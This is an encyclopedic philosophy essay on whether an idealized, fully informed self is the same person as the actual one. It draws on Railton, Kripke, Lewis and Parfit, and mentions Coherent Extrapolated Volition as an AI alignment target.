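# Personal identity between an actual person and their idealized self

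## The idealized self and the objection that it is someone else

An idealized self is an actual person as they would be after specified improvements, such as full information, faster thought or a better character. Since the nineteenth century, some philosophers have explained what is good for a person by asking what their idealized self would want. Since 2004, some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very powerful AI should serve human wishes after a similar correction. Both ideas need some link between the idealized self and the actual person. If the improvements go far enough, the idealized self may be so different that it seems to be someone else, and then it is unclear why its wishes should bear on the actual person's life.

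Suppose a thirsty man reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. Muehlhauser and Williamson, the latter writing as crazy88, use this case in a post on the discussion site LessWrong to show that what someone desires can differ from what is good for them. Few people would think that moving the glass away overrides the man's will, since he wanted water and was wrong about the glass. His idealized self, who knows the glass holds bleach, differs from him by a single belief.

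Corrections of this kind are hard to stop, as Noggle (1999) shows with a series of cases in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*. Someone wants a wrench only because he falsely believes it will do the job. Cathy would love a cat but doesn't want one because she wrongly thinks she is allergic. Dave is lonely and has no false beliefs about cats, but it has never occurred to him that one would be good company. Other people believe friends who tell them that opera is worth hearing, but have no wish to go until they have heard some. Some tastes need training as well as exposure. A person may also be too shy to enjoy singing in public or too impatient to appreciate being a parent, and might find either life rewarding with a different temperament. If the present desires are treated as mistaken in every case and a corrected self is consulted instead, that self ends up with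 a different education, different tastes and a different personality. But shyness is not a false belief, and the shy person's indifference to singing counts as a mistake only if one already supposes that singing would be good for them.

### Theories that consult an idealized self

A full-information theory holds that what is good for you is what you would want, or want yourself to want, if you were fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who relied on people fully acquainted with two options to judge which was better. Sobel lists Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi, Richard Hare and James Griffin among its later defenders.

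Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered the suggestion that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. The suggestion specifies what he would desire now because some ways of living corrupt the desires of those who live them. A man can end his days content with a debased life, and Sidgwick did not want his lack of regret to count as proof that he had chosen well. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971; rev. ed. 1999), defined a person's good as the successful execution of a rational plan of life, meaning the plan they would settle on after careful reflection on all the relevant facts.

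Critics most often discuss the version in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines A+, a version of an actual individual, A, who has "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about the laws of nature and about A's constitution, circumstances and history. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ found himself in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Asking what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ would want for himself, deals with a difficulty that Muehlhauser and Williamson illustrate with a trip to the cinema. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, but a fully informed self already knows them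 and has no desire to look.

Yudkowsky (2004) applied the same device to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, arguing that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts this proposal as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. The position paper *Position* (2026) accepts an idealized target but holds that even extrapolated wishes should not override honesty and lawfulness.

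### Four kinds of change

These theories require different improvements, and the differences matter a good deal for whether the improved self is still you. Agnes, an invented example, is forty-one and runs the bakery her father left her. She is devout, loyal to the brother who works beside her, quick to lose her temper and not much interested in what other people feel. She left school at sixteen and has no ear for music. More than anything, she wants to keep the bakery open.

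*More information* changes what Agnes believes. She learns that a supplier has been cheating her and that the money will run out within two years. She still wants to keep the bakery open, but she now also wants another supplier and a loan.

*More or faster thinking* lets Agnes draw more conclusions from the same beliefs, with the same mental abilities. Given a month's reflection in an afternoon, she works out that she could close the shop front and bake for restaurants. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see a much simpler way after another week's thought.

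*Greater mental capacity* changes what Agnes can grasp. She can now follow a difficult proof or a string quartet, and she can feel what the girl at the counter feels when Agnes shouts. Yudkowsky combines capacity with speed. He says that "think faster" also covers thinking smarter, with more neurons if need be, and that the present self may then find the resulting wishes harder to understand. Rawls's Aristotelian Principle gives a reason to keep the two apart. It holds that people enjoy exercising their abilities, and enjoy it more as the exercise grows more complex, so that someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. Rawls offers this as a tendency with exceptions. If it is roughly right, an Agnes with large new abilities would probably find baking dull without having discovered anything wrong with it.

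*Altered character* changes what she cares about. The last Agnes is patient and impartial. She has lost her faith, and she sees her attachment to her father's shop as grief that went on too long. She wants the actual Agnes to want to sell the bakery and spend the money on caring for strangers.

Theories disagree most over this last kind of change. Rawls imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and concludes that if this really is his nature, and nobody can feasibly alter it, then counting grass is his good. An idealization that first changed the man's character would give a different answer. Yudkowsky explicitly includes changes of character, but only in the direction the person already wishes to change. A later statement of his proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, instead appeals to what people would want if they knew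 themselves perfectly and had better self-control or a better ability to modify themselves. These conditions concern partly information and partly character.

### Why information does not stay information

Full information about a life seems to include what it is like to live it, which makes it hard to keep the idealized self recognizable by adding only information. Sidgwick already required a forecast "emotional as well as intellectual". *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) reconstructs how the requirements accumulate. The first claim is that a thing is good for me if I desire it. Desires for harmful drugs refute that claim, so the theory adds full information about the thing. I might not understand the information, so the theory adds the capacity to understand it. Understanding may still not tell me how a thing would affect me, so the theory adds experience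 of all the lives open to me. My new desires should also fit my other desires and what I know, so the theory adds instrumental rationality, the ability to choose means that serve my ends.

An example in Norlin's (1995) review of Connie Rosati's attack on these theories shows most clearly how acquiring information can require a change of character. A person who freely points out friends' faults may lack empathy for them, but that person's idealized self must have it to grasp fully how uncomfortable the criticism makes them. Similarly, Agnes can learn as a bare fact that her shouting upsets the girl at the counter, but to know how it feels to be shouted at by Agnes, she needs a sympathy she lacks. Gaining that sympathy would make her a different sort of employer.

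The strength of this pressure depends on the choice. The bleach and Lonnie's milk require no new emotional capacity, only information that a chemist or a doctor could supply. Choices between whole ways of life are harder. Muehlhauser and Williamson report Sobel's argument that some lives can only be evaluated by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. If so, nobody can fully inform Agnes about the contemplative life or the life of a musician without changing her in other ways.

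Norlin suggests avoiding the objection by defining "full information" as everything the person is capable of knowing. This keeps the idealized Agnes similar to the actual Agnes, but it also builds Agnes's blind spots into the definition of her good, including some she might be glad to lose.

Improving character outright instead raises the problem of which traits count as improvements. Noggle observes that he might want a life of asceticism if he became more spiritual, and an MBA if he became more worldly. A belief is correct if it is true, but any comparable test for a personality presupposes an account of the good life. A theorist who wants to stay neutral has to make the idealized self consider every option from the standpoint of every personality the person could develop, which produces what Noggle calls an "almost godlike" being. Sobel's defence of idealizing suggests a limit. He thinks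 we inform someone's desires so that they can respond to what an option would really be like, much as a taster cleans the palate before comparing ice creams. That would justify giving Agnes sympathy where she needs it to understand something, but not making her patient merely because patience is a virtue.

### Idealization and extrapolation

Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish an idealized agent from an extrapolated agent. An idealized agent is a version of the person with certain ideal features, such as logical omniscience or infinite speed of thought. An extrapolated agent is what the person would be like after certain changes or experiences, and need not be ideal in any respect. An extrapolated agent must come from the original by a process, whereas a theorist can specify an idealized agent in any way. In practice the terms overlap, because idealization is whatever set of changes turns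 a description of the actual self into the idealized self, and extrapolation carries out those changes step by step, beginning with the actual self.

Whether an idealized self is the same person as the actual one may depend as much on how she came about as on what she is like. Suppose a theorist describes a patient, impartial, all-knowing woman and labels her Agnes. The only grounds for identifying her with Agnes are then whatever similarities the description preserves. Suppose instead that Agnes studies, travels, argues and reflects for centuries, and ends up just like that woman. A history then connects the two, and most of its steps may be no larger than those in an ordinary life.

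If a person becomes their idealized self through a history of changes, the order of those changes may affect the outcome. Agnes might keep her faith if she reads theology before economics, but lose it if she reads economics first. Railton suggests in a note that a sequence of small changes in belief could lead all the way to A+ if their order makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could say anything useful about the design of an AI. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible Freds would probably design different ones, and asks whether today's Fred would recognize any of them.

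### The different-person objection

Many critics of full-information theories share a worry that fits into a short argument:

1. The idealized self differs from you so much that it is not you.
2. The wishes of someone who is not you have no special standing in settling what is good for you or what you want.
3. So the idealized self's wishes have no special standing in settling what is good for you or what you want.

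A self has special standing if its wishes have a claim on you because of its relation to you, beyond the claim that any wise stranger's advice would have. The conclusion concerns only this extra claim. Lonnie should drink the clear fluids even if Lonnie-Plus is a stranger, because a competent doctor would tell him the same.

Shemmer illustrates the worry with an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. That self's desire to tackle a hard problem seems to have little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes David, whose idealized self might love music and so want the actual David to go to a nearby festival. If the actual David has no feeling for music, Zhuang argues, it is odd to say that going would be good for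 him. Rosati holds that becoming fully informed could change someone's personality so much that she might reasonably deny that the resulting person is her. Mark Johnston, whom Noggle quotes, thinks a person can hear what their ideal observer would value and answer "So what?" without contempt for reason.

These examples do not all support the same premise. The labourer and David show that an idealized self may have interests the actual self does not share, but that also happens within one life. If David took lessons and came to love music next year, he would still be David, so premise 1 needs more than a difference in tastes. The objection also needs a single reading of "not you" that makes both premises true. On a loose reading, a friend can be a different person since she stopped drinking without the old friend having died. Premise 1 is then easy to accept for the last version of Agnes,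 but premise 2 loses most of its appeal, because the sober friend's views about the drinker's life are hardly a stranger's. On the strict reading, premise 2 is more plausible, but premise 1 requires an argument that a large enough change of mind or character ends a person's existence.

Railton can reply to premise 2. In his theory, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's wants merely reflect those facts. An idealized self of this kind is like a measuring instrument, which does not have to be identical with what it measures. Muehlhauser and Williamson make a similar point about AI. They say that extrapolating a person's wishes is meant to help an AI find out what is of value to that person, and need not define that value.

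The reply has a weakness, which Railton partly concedes when he notes that the added information and powers may disturb the psychology the theorist wants to measure. Shemmer raises a stronger objection. A man may want his neighbour to clean their common path more often, but this shows nothing about the neighbour's good. What one self wants another to want is a guide to the other's good only if there is goodwill between them, and full information does not guarantee goodwill. The theorist cannot simply stipulate it either, because goodwill means caring about the other's well-being, which is what the theory is meant to explain. Defenders have tended to assume that there is goodwill between the two selves because they are the same person, but premise 1 denies that they are.

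Three questions are easily confused here. The first is whether the idealized Agnes is numerically identical to Agnes, meaning one and the same person rather than someone exactly like her. The second is whether she bears to Agnes the relation that matters in survival, the one that gives Agnes reason to care about a future life as her own. Some philosophers think this relation is psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and other mental links, rather than identity. The third is whether the idealized Agnes's wishes have standing for Agnes.

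Whether someone is Agnes does not settle whether that person's wishes have authority over her. At seven Agnes wanted to join a circus, and although that child was certainly Agnes, the wish has no authority over her now. She may save for her old age because she cares about the old woman's comfort, without granting that the old woman's religious opinions should overrule her own. And if she appoints a friend to run her affairs, the friend's decisions have standing for her, though the friend is not Agnes. Someone who rejects premise 2 can therefore grant that the idealized Agnes is another woman and still hold that this woman's wish to see the bakery sold should carry some weight with Agnes.

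## What it means for a merely possible person to be you

Theories of personal identity usually try to explain what makes someone the same person at two times, such as Agnes at seven, when she wanted to join a circus, and at forty-one, when she runs a bakery. Both the child and the adult exist at some date, and thirty-four years of history connect them. The idealized Agnes usually never exists, since nobody will teach the real one everything about her supplier, her brother's feelings and the life of a musician. A claim about what Agnes would want if she knew these things compares an actual woman with a possible one, and theories of identity over time do not directly cover that comparison.

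### Three ways to be fully informed

The phrase "the person Agnes would be if she were fully informed" has at least three readings.

On the *other-life reading*, it refers to a woman who shares Agnes's parents, biological beginnings, and perhaps infancy, but has lived differently from early on. She learned music as a small child, stayed at school, and travelled. She has few of Agnes's memories, may never have worked in the bakery, and may hardly know the brother to whom Agnes is so loyal.

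On the *branching reading*, history runs as it did until today and then takes another course, in which Agnes starts learning tomorrow morning. This woman shares all forty-one years of the actual Agnes's life. She remembers inheriting the shop and shouting at the girl at the counter, and she wanted to keep the bakery open until something she learned changed her mind. Extrapolation fits this reading best, because it starts from the actual self.

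On the *predictive reading*, there is no second woman. In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, Yudkowsky describes an AI that observes a human and builds an abstract model of how that person makes decisions. If the AI can separate what the person ultimately values from what they believe, it can replace the beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and run the model again. A model of the thirsty man will predict that he drinks the bleach, and the corrected model will predict that he wants water. For Agnes, the output would be a statement, perhaps that she would want another supplier and a loan. The statement may be true or false, and it may be evidence of what is good for her, but it could not be her, because it has no parents, body or memories.

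This seems to make the different-person objection irrelevant, since nobody expects a prediction to be the person it concerns. But the prediction has to be about something. If it concerns what Agnes would say after a certain course of learning, it is about the woman in the branch, and one can still ask whether that woman is Agnes. If the AI has swapped one set of beliefs for another, and Agnes could never have come to hold the new set in the course of her life, it is unclear what would make the prediction correct. Muehlhauser and Williamson also worry that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person might itself be a moral agent. In that case the computer would contain another actual individual, and her relation to Agnes would need its own explanation.

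### Kripke on who might have been whom

The other two readings both need a possible woman who is Agnes. Saul Kripke gives the most straightforward account of how there can be one in *Naming and Necessity*, from lectures he gave in 1970. Philosophers use "possible world" for a complete way things could have been, and Kripke holds that we stipulate possible worlds rather than discover them. Someone who says that Nixon might have lost the 1968 election is already talking about Nixon, and the loser in the imagined situation is Nixon because the speaker set it up that way. Some philosophers thought the speaker first needs a test, stated purely in terms of qualities, for picking out Nixon in that world. Kripke replies that this treats a possible world as a foreign country seen through a telescope, where an observer can make out a man's red hair but not whether he is Nixon.

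If Kripke is right, a theorist can begin with Agnes and ask what she would want if she knew more, rather than begin with an anonymous wise woman and look for enough similarities to call her Agnes. The question is then about Agnes, but the situation it describes may still be impossible. Kripke acknowledges this limit, and doubts, for instance, that Nixon could have been an inanimate object. Someone who presses the different-person objection therefore has to argue that Agnes herself could not have had such a mind or character.

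Kripke's best-known limit on what is possible for a person concerns origins. He asks whether Elizabeth II could have been the daughter of Mr. and Mrs. Truman. She might have become a pauper, or someone might have switched her with another baby. But Kripke thinks a child from a different sperm and egg would have been another woman, even if she closely resembled Elizabeth and became Queen of England.

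He relies mainly on intuition for people, but he sketches an argument for material objects. Suppose a carpenter made a table, B, from a block of wood, A. The question is whether B could have come from a different block, C. In one possible situation, the carpenter makes B from A and also makes a second table, D, from C. B and D are distinct there, and things that are distinct in one possible situation are distinct in all of them. So if the carpenter had made only D, it would still not have been B. The argument assumes that the table made from C is D in both situations, and someone who thinks origins are inessential could refuse to accept this.

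Even if Kripke is right about origins, his view rules out very few idealizations, because it mostly restricts how a life begins, not how it may continue. In a long note he distinguishes what a thing must retain to go on existing from what properties it could never have lacked, and his lecture concerns the second. He observes that when Timothy Sprigge asked whether the Queen could have been human "at no stage in her existence", Sprigge presumably chose his words to allow for a witch turning her into a swan. An Agnes born to her actual parents likewise satisfies the requirement about origins even if she later acquires a mind a thousand times larger, but it remains to be shown that she would survive the enlargement.

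One proposal joins the two questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity* explains that, on this proposal, a playwright in another possible world is Bertrand Russell if his life begins exactly as Russell's did and develops from there with the continuity normal in a human life. This suits the branching reading well. The other-life reading is harder to accommodate, because Russell's earliest history could surely have been slightly different too, and something other than an identical beginning would then have to make that infant Russell. Having the same parents may be necessary, but it isn't enough, since Agnes and her brother have the same parents and are different people.

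### Animals and brains

Whether Agnes could survive becoming her idealized self depends on what sort of thing she is. Philosophers such as Eric Olson and David DeGrazia think she is a human animal. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) calls the biological criterion, someone at another time is Agnes if and only if their biological organism is continuous with hers. Agnes needs no mental link to that individual, so she was once a fetus, and she would still exist if an accident left her permanently unconscious.

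On the animal view, therefore, a person can survive very large changes to their living body. If a treatment gave Agnes billions of extra neurons, she would be the same animal with a bigger brain. Surgeons could even replace her cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought and memory, with an improved one that held different memories and loyalties, and she would still be Agnes as long as the organism stayed alive. But a computer running a copy of her mind is not an organism, so it would not be Agnes, even if the copy differed from her mind only in having a corrected belief about the supplier.

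Many people find the result about the replaced cerebrum hard to accept. If surgeons moved Agnes's own cerebrum into another woman's body and kept Agnes's old body alive without it, the woman who woke up would remember the bakery and ask for her brother. Most people think she would be Agnes, but a defender of the animal view has to say that Agnes is the unconscious body and that the woman who woke up is mistaken about who she is. DeGrazia admits that the case is a problem for the view.

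One response is to say that we go where our brain goes. Agnes would then still be Agnes after her brain was enlarged, provided the growth added to the old brain and did not destroy it. If surgeons replaced her brain with a better one, the woman with the better brain would be somebody else. If technicians swapped Agnes's neurons for artificial ones over ten years, whether she survived would depend on whether a brain can outlast its original material, and the transplant case does not help answer that. It may not even show that identity depends on the brain itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article attributes the common judgment that Agnes goes with her transplanted brain to the fact that her psychology survives in the recipient, and in this case her psychology and her brain move together. If the surgeons had wiped the cerebrum clean before moving it, I doubt many people would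 say that Agnes had moved with it.

If Kripke's view of origins and the animal view are both right, the patient and impartial Agnes who wants the bakery sold can be strictly identical to the actual Agnes. Premise 1 of the different-person objection, that the idealized self is not you, would then be false. But this is of limited help to the full-information theorist. Take two possible women with Agnes's parents and biological beginnings, both fully informed. One grew up among people who taught her to revere her family's trade, and she wants the actual Agnes to keep the bakery. The other grew up among people who taught her to despise it, and she wants Agnes to sell. Both are equally Agnes, so identity gives no reason to listen to one over the other. If identity alone gave their wishes special standing, it would give the same standing to the wishes of every possible Agnes, including the cruel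 and deluded ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article raises the related objection that biological continuity seems irrelevant to practical concerns such as looking forward to a future experience or being responsible for a past action. DeGrazia replies that the problem is much smaller than it looks in the world as we know it. That reply is fair for ordinary life, where the same living body nearly always comes with much the same mind, but it is less convincing here because an idealization can keep the organism and change almost everything else. A theorist could still make identity a requirement, so that only a possible Agnes may speak for Agnes, and explain the rest of her authority by the information she has. But the theorist would then have to explain why coming from a particular egg should qualify anyone to give advice about a bakery.

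### Lewis's counterparts

David Lewis argues in *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic* (1968) that you exist only in the actual world. In other possible worlds you have counterparts, who resemble you closely in important respects, and more closely than anything else in their worlds does. They "are not really you", he writes, though he is willing to call them the people you would have been. On this view, it is true that Agnes might have been a musician if some possible world contains a counterpart of hers who is one.

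At first this seems to concede the different-person objection, since the idealized self really is someone else. Kripke raised a similar objection using the example of Hubert Humphrey, who lost to Nixon in 1968. Humphrey might wonder whether he could have won, but he "could not care less" about the victory of another man who resembles him. Merricks, in *The End of Counterpart Theory*, likewise objects that facts about a happier man elsewhere, however similar, do not answer a question about Merricks.

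The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis’s Metaphysics* reports Lewis's reply that Humphrey himself might have won, and that his counterpart's victory makes this true. Whether or not that satisfies Kripke, I think it means that counterpart theory doesn't establish premise 1 by itself. If Lewis is right, all truths about what might have happened to a person work this way. The thirsty man would have left the glass alone had he known about the bleach, and this is true because a counterpart does leave it alone. If a counterpart's wishes lacked standing just because the counterpart is a separate individual, the smallest correction would be as useless as the largest. The objector has to make the stronger claim that the last version of Agnes is too unlike her to be a counterpart at all.

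Whether she is too unlike depends on which similarities count. Lewis (1971), in *Counterparts of Persons and Their Bodies*, holds that a person who is identical with their body can still have different counterparts as a person and as a body, because different traits matter under each description. He allows that some of his personal counterparts might be robots that are almost persons. *Equivocation and the Paradoxes* (2001), a teaching handout on Lewis's view, compares "could have been a robot" with "is tall". The same man can be tall for a dwarf but not for a basketball player, and someone who calls him tall without any context may not have said anything definite. In the same way, we often hold people's origins fixed and let their careers vary, but we can relax that standard to ask what Joe Biden would have been like with different parents.

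Agnes's doctor, thinking about what her body could have become, might give most weight to her parents and constitution. By that standard, the patient, faithless Agnes is a counterpart. She probably isn't one if the standard is her brother's, since he might give most weight to Agnes's faith, her temper and her loyalty to him. A devout cousin in the same possible world, who runs a bakery with a brother of her own, might resemble Agnes more closely. Fred Feldman objected to Lewis that a person could surely have been quite different from the way they are. Lewis answered that two kinds of similarity are involved, so that the counterpart resembles the person in one respect, perhaps origin, and differs in others. An extreme idealization can therefore still be a counterpart, but only by a standard that leaves out most of what the idealization changes.

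Unlike identity, the counterpart relation can fail to hold across a series of small changes. If Agnes is identical to a second woman and the second to a third, then Agnes is identical to the third. Roderick Chisholm showed how this can cause trouble with a case in which Adam is slightly more like Noah, and Noah slightly more like Adam, and the change is repeated until they have exchanged their entire roles. If each step preserves identity, Adam could have been exactly as Noah was, and Noah as Adam was. Lewis avoids this result because a counterpart of your counterpart may not resemble you enough to be your counterpart. In a series of ever wiser women starting with Agnes, each might be someone the previous woman could have been, even though Agnes could not have been the last. Lewis also allows a person to have two counterparts in one world. If the embryo that became Agnes had split, one twin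 might have become a theologian and the other an economist, with opposite views about the bakery and equally good claims to be who Agnes would have been.

The branching reading has an advantage here. Lewis compares whole persons, and the woman in the branch shares forty-one years with Agnes. Anyone who gives that shared past enough weight will count her as a counterpart even after centuries of study. But Lewis's theory doesn't require anyone to do so, since he thinks it is ultimately up to us which similarities to prioritize. Two people could agree on every fact about the last Agnes and still disagree about whether Agnes could have been her, because one cares most about a shared past and the other about shared loyalties. If they agreed on a standard, most cases would have a definite answer. But a sensible standard for deciding whose wishes should guide Agnes would use the similarities that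 give Agnes reason to follow another self's wishes. They would have to know what those similarities are before they could say whether the last Agnes is Agnes.

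## Psychological continuity and whether identity is what matters

Many philosophers think that Agnes's psychology makes her the same person from one day to the next. On this view, the woman who wakes up in Agnes's bed tomorrow is Agnes because she will remember today, open the shop as Agnes planned, and still love Agnes's brother. This may help explain why Agnes should listen to an idealized self, because it links the two women by things Agnes cares about. The view is about a person at two times, so it applies most easily to the branching reading, on which Agnes starts learning tomorrow and changes step by step.

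### Connectedness and continuity

John Locke, in the seventeenth century, held roughly that you are whoever had the past experiences you can now remember. Thomas Reid objected with a story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A forty-year-old officer remembers, as he captures an enemy flag, that he stole apples when he was ten. At eighty, he is a general who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten stealing the apples. Locke's view implies that the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but that the general is not the boy. This is impossible because identity is *transitive*: if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

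Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, repairs Locke's view by counting other mental links besides memory and letting the links form chains. A direct psychological connection holds when someone remembers an experience they had, carries out an intention they formed earlier, or keeps a belief, desire or character trait.

*Psychological connectedness* consists of particular direct psychological connections. It comes in degrees, since anywhere from one to thousands of connections may link two days of a life. Parfit calls connectedness *strong* when there are enough connections. He accepts that nobody can say precisely how many are enough, but suggests that there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the life of nearly every actual person.

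*Psychological continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

On what Parfit calls the Psychological Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no different person is also continuous with the past one. Identity consists in nothing more than these facts. The general is therefore the same person as the boy, even though he has forgotten the apples, because each day from the boy's life to the general's is strongly connected psychologically to the next.

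Strong connectedness alone cannot be the criterion of identity, because it is not transitive, as identity must be. Agnes today is strongly connected to Agnes yesterday, who was strongly connected to Agnes the day before, and so on back to the child who wanted to join a circus. But few direct connections link that child to the woman of forty-one. Continuity is transitive as long as the chains run in the same direction through time, since joining two end to end makes a longer chain.

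Parfit distinguishes three versions of the psychological criterion, which differ in what may cause the continuity. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which for memory includes the survival of the brain. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause. On the narrow version, even a radical change preserves continuity of character if it comes from deliberate effort, growing older, or a natural response to experience, but not if it is unwanted and someone produces it by tampering with the brain. So Agnes's character would remain continuous if she became patient by practising, or by seeing the girl at the counter cry, but not if surgeons made her patient against her will.

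### Methuselah

Continuity can hold between two ends of a life that have almost nothing in common. David Lewis explored this in *Survival and Identity* (1976) with the biblical Methuselah, who lives for 969 years but keeps forgetting and changing. At 100 he still remembers his childhood. By 150 he remembers hardly anything from before he was 20, and by 220 he has kept almost nothing of the opinions and character he had at 90. He learns not to set distant goals, because he will have stopped caring about them by the time he could achieve them.

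On Parfit's criterion, Methuselah is one person for all 969 years, since each day is strongly connected to the next. Lewis requires connectedness as well as continuity, and concludes that Methuselah becomes a different person after a century and a half or so. Campbell (2001) points out in *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* that Lewis accepts that a body which outlives its connections constitutes different people at different times. Any exact limit would be arbitrary, but if it is 137 years, every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is the whole life of some person, and a new person begins at every moment. Lewis makes this less alarming by counting people who share their present stage as one, but it is still odd for a single body to constitute so many people.

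Parfit prefers to say that there is one person throughout a life and to describe its parts as different selves. He imagines people with everlasting bodies whose distinctive psychological connections last only about five hundred years. When one of them says she once explored the Himalayas, her listeners cannot assume that she remembers it, had a similar character then, or still has any of the same plans. Parfit suggests that such people could use "I" only for the part of their lives to which they are most strongly connected, and call the rest earlier and later selves. He had already used this way of talking in *Later selves and moral principles* to describe a young Russian nobleman who fears that he will lose his ideals.

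Lewis and Parfit agree on what Methuselah has kept and lost, and that the loss matters. Parfit argues that continuity alone leaves out much of what people want from survival. Suppose that from now on Agnes will remember only the previous day. Her memory would be continuous, because each day would overlap with the next, yet within two days she would have forgotten her father, her childhood and everything else she knew of her own past. She could also stop loving her brother without any break in continuity. Most people would deeply regret such changes. Parfit concludes that connectedness and continuity both matter, and says he knows of no argument that either matters more.

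### A simplified model of gradual change

An example with invented numbers helps show how one of the two relations can hold without the other. Suppose Agnes has 100 psychological features, all of equal weight. Each stage of learning replaces a tenth of the features she has at that point, and original and newer features are equally likely to be replaced. Two stages are strongly connected if they share at least fifty features. After *n* stages, Agnes keeps about 100 × 0.9ⁿ of her original features.

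| Stages of learning | Original features left | Strongly connected to the start? | Continuous with the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | about 53 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | about 48 | No | Yes |
| 22 | fewer than 10 | No | Yes |

Each stage shares ninety features with the one before, so psychological continuity is never broken. But the woman at the final stage has fewer than a tenth of Agnes's original features. She is still Agnes on the Psychological Criterion, provided the cause is of the right kind and nobody else is continuous with Agnes in the same way.

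The seventh stage falls on the other side of the line only because the model uses Parfit's figure of one half. In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, Gustafsson repeats Anthony Brueckner's complaint that this number is not special. He adds that a cut-off makes some sense in a theory of identity, because identity is all or nothing, but less sense in a theory of why we care about surviving, because our reasons for caring could come in degrees.

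The result also depends on which features change. If each stage replaced the ten newest features, the same ten would keep changing and ninety of the originals would last indefinitely, whereas replacing the ten oldest would leave none of the originals after ten stages. The rate of change is the same in both cases, so knowing only that an idealization proceeds in small steps tells us very little about whether the original person survives it. The model also gives Agnes's taste in tea the same weight as her loyalty to her brother, unlike a theory that weights values above beliefs.

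Even the features that survive may be ones Agnes shares with many other people. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing in two, as amoebae do. An unbroken chain links the first, Eve, to the fiftieth down the line, Quinquagesima. Quinquagesima has inherited general knowledge and abilities from Eve, such as how to speak and swim, but nothing that distinguished Eve from anyone else in the community. If Agnes's last few original features are arithmetic and riding a bicycle, they link her to the final woman no more closely than to most of her customers. Gustafsson warns that a theory of identity would be circular if it appealed to *distinctive* features, because features are distinctive when they differ between different people, and the theory is supposed to explain what makes them different people.

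### Faster thought and sudden jumps

Thinking faster would not in itself change Agnes, but the extra thinking it allowed might. If her mind ran a thousand times faster from tomorrow, she would start with the same beliefs, loyalties and temper. After one calendar year she would have lived through a thousand years of reflection, twice as long as psychological connections last among Parfit's everlasting people. By then she might have revised most of what she believed and wanted.

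Parfit's threshold is stated in days, but it is unclear what counts as a day for someone like this, since each calendar day would contain nearly three years of her thought. If she did all thousand years of thinking overnight, very few connections might link one calendar day to the next, though each day of her thinking would still overlap with the day after. It seems sensible to count days as she lives them. Gustafsson similarly orders a time traveller's connections by the traveller's own time rather than the calendar. An idealization can therefore be gradual for the person who undergoes it even if it looks instantaneous to everyone else.

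In a real jump, no one lives through the intermediate stages. Suppose that an AI works out what Agnes would be like after twenty-two stages of learning and rebuilds her mind overnight to match. The woman who wakes up has the same ten or so of Agnes's original features as the woman who got there gradually. The two could be alike in every belief and desire, though the woman who jumped would falsely remember learning gradually. But only the gradual learner is linked to Agnes by a chain of strong connectedness, so on the Psychological Criterion only she is Agnes.

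If continuity were all that mattered, Agnes should view the jump as something like death and the slow route as ordinary survival. If connectedness matters too, the slow route is less reassuring, because she will have lost just as much by the end. She may still have good reasons to prefer it. The changes would come from reading and argument, which are normal causes, and she could stop if she disliked how she was changing. But these are reasons to prefer a certain kind of process, and a process in which the person at each stage approves the next small change could still end with someone Agnes would not recognize.

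### Dividing one person into two

The reason for Parfit's rule that nobody else may be continuous with the past person is a case he calls My Division. He imagines that he is one of identical triplets and that an accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Both patients wake up believing that they are Parfit, with his character and apparent memories of his life.

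The case assumes that each half of his brain could support his whole mind. If the surgeons moved his whole brain into one brother's body, he would survive. People have also survived with only one working hemisphere. So, given the assumption, he would survive if the surgeons transplanted half of his brain and destroyed the rest. Parfit then asks of transplanting both halves, "How could a double success be a failure?" It is hard to believe that he would fail to survive merely because the surgeons successfully transplanted the other half too.

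Yet Parfit cannot easily be identical to the resulting people. Nothing about either of them could make that one Parfit and not the other. If he were both, he would be in two places and could play tennis against himself without knowing it. Parfit concludes that he is best described as neither. His identity ends, but his relation to each man contains everything that an ordinary person has in surviving until tomorrow. He compares someone who regards division as death to someone who refuses a drug that would double his years of life, since the only difference is that in division the extra years run at the same time as the others.

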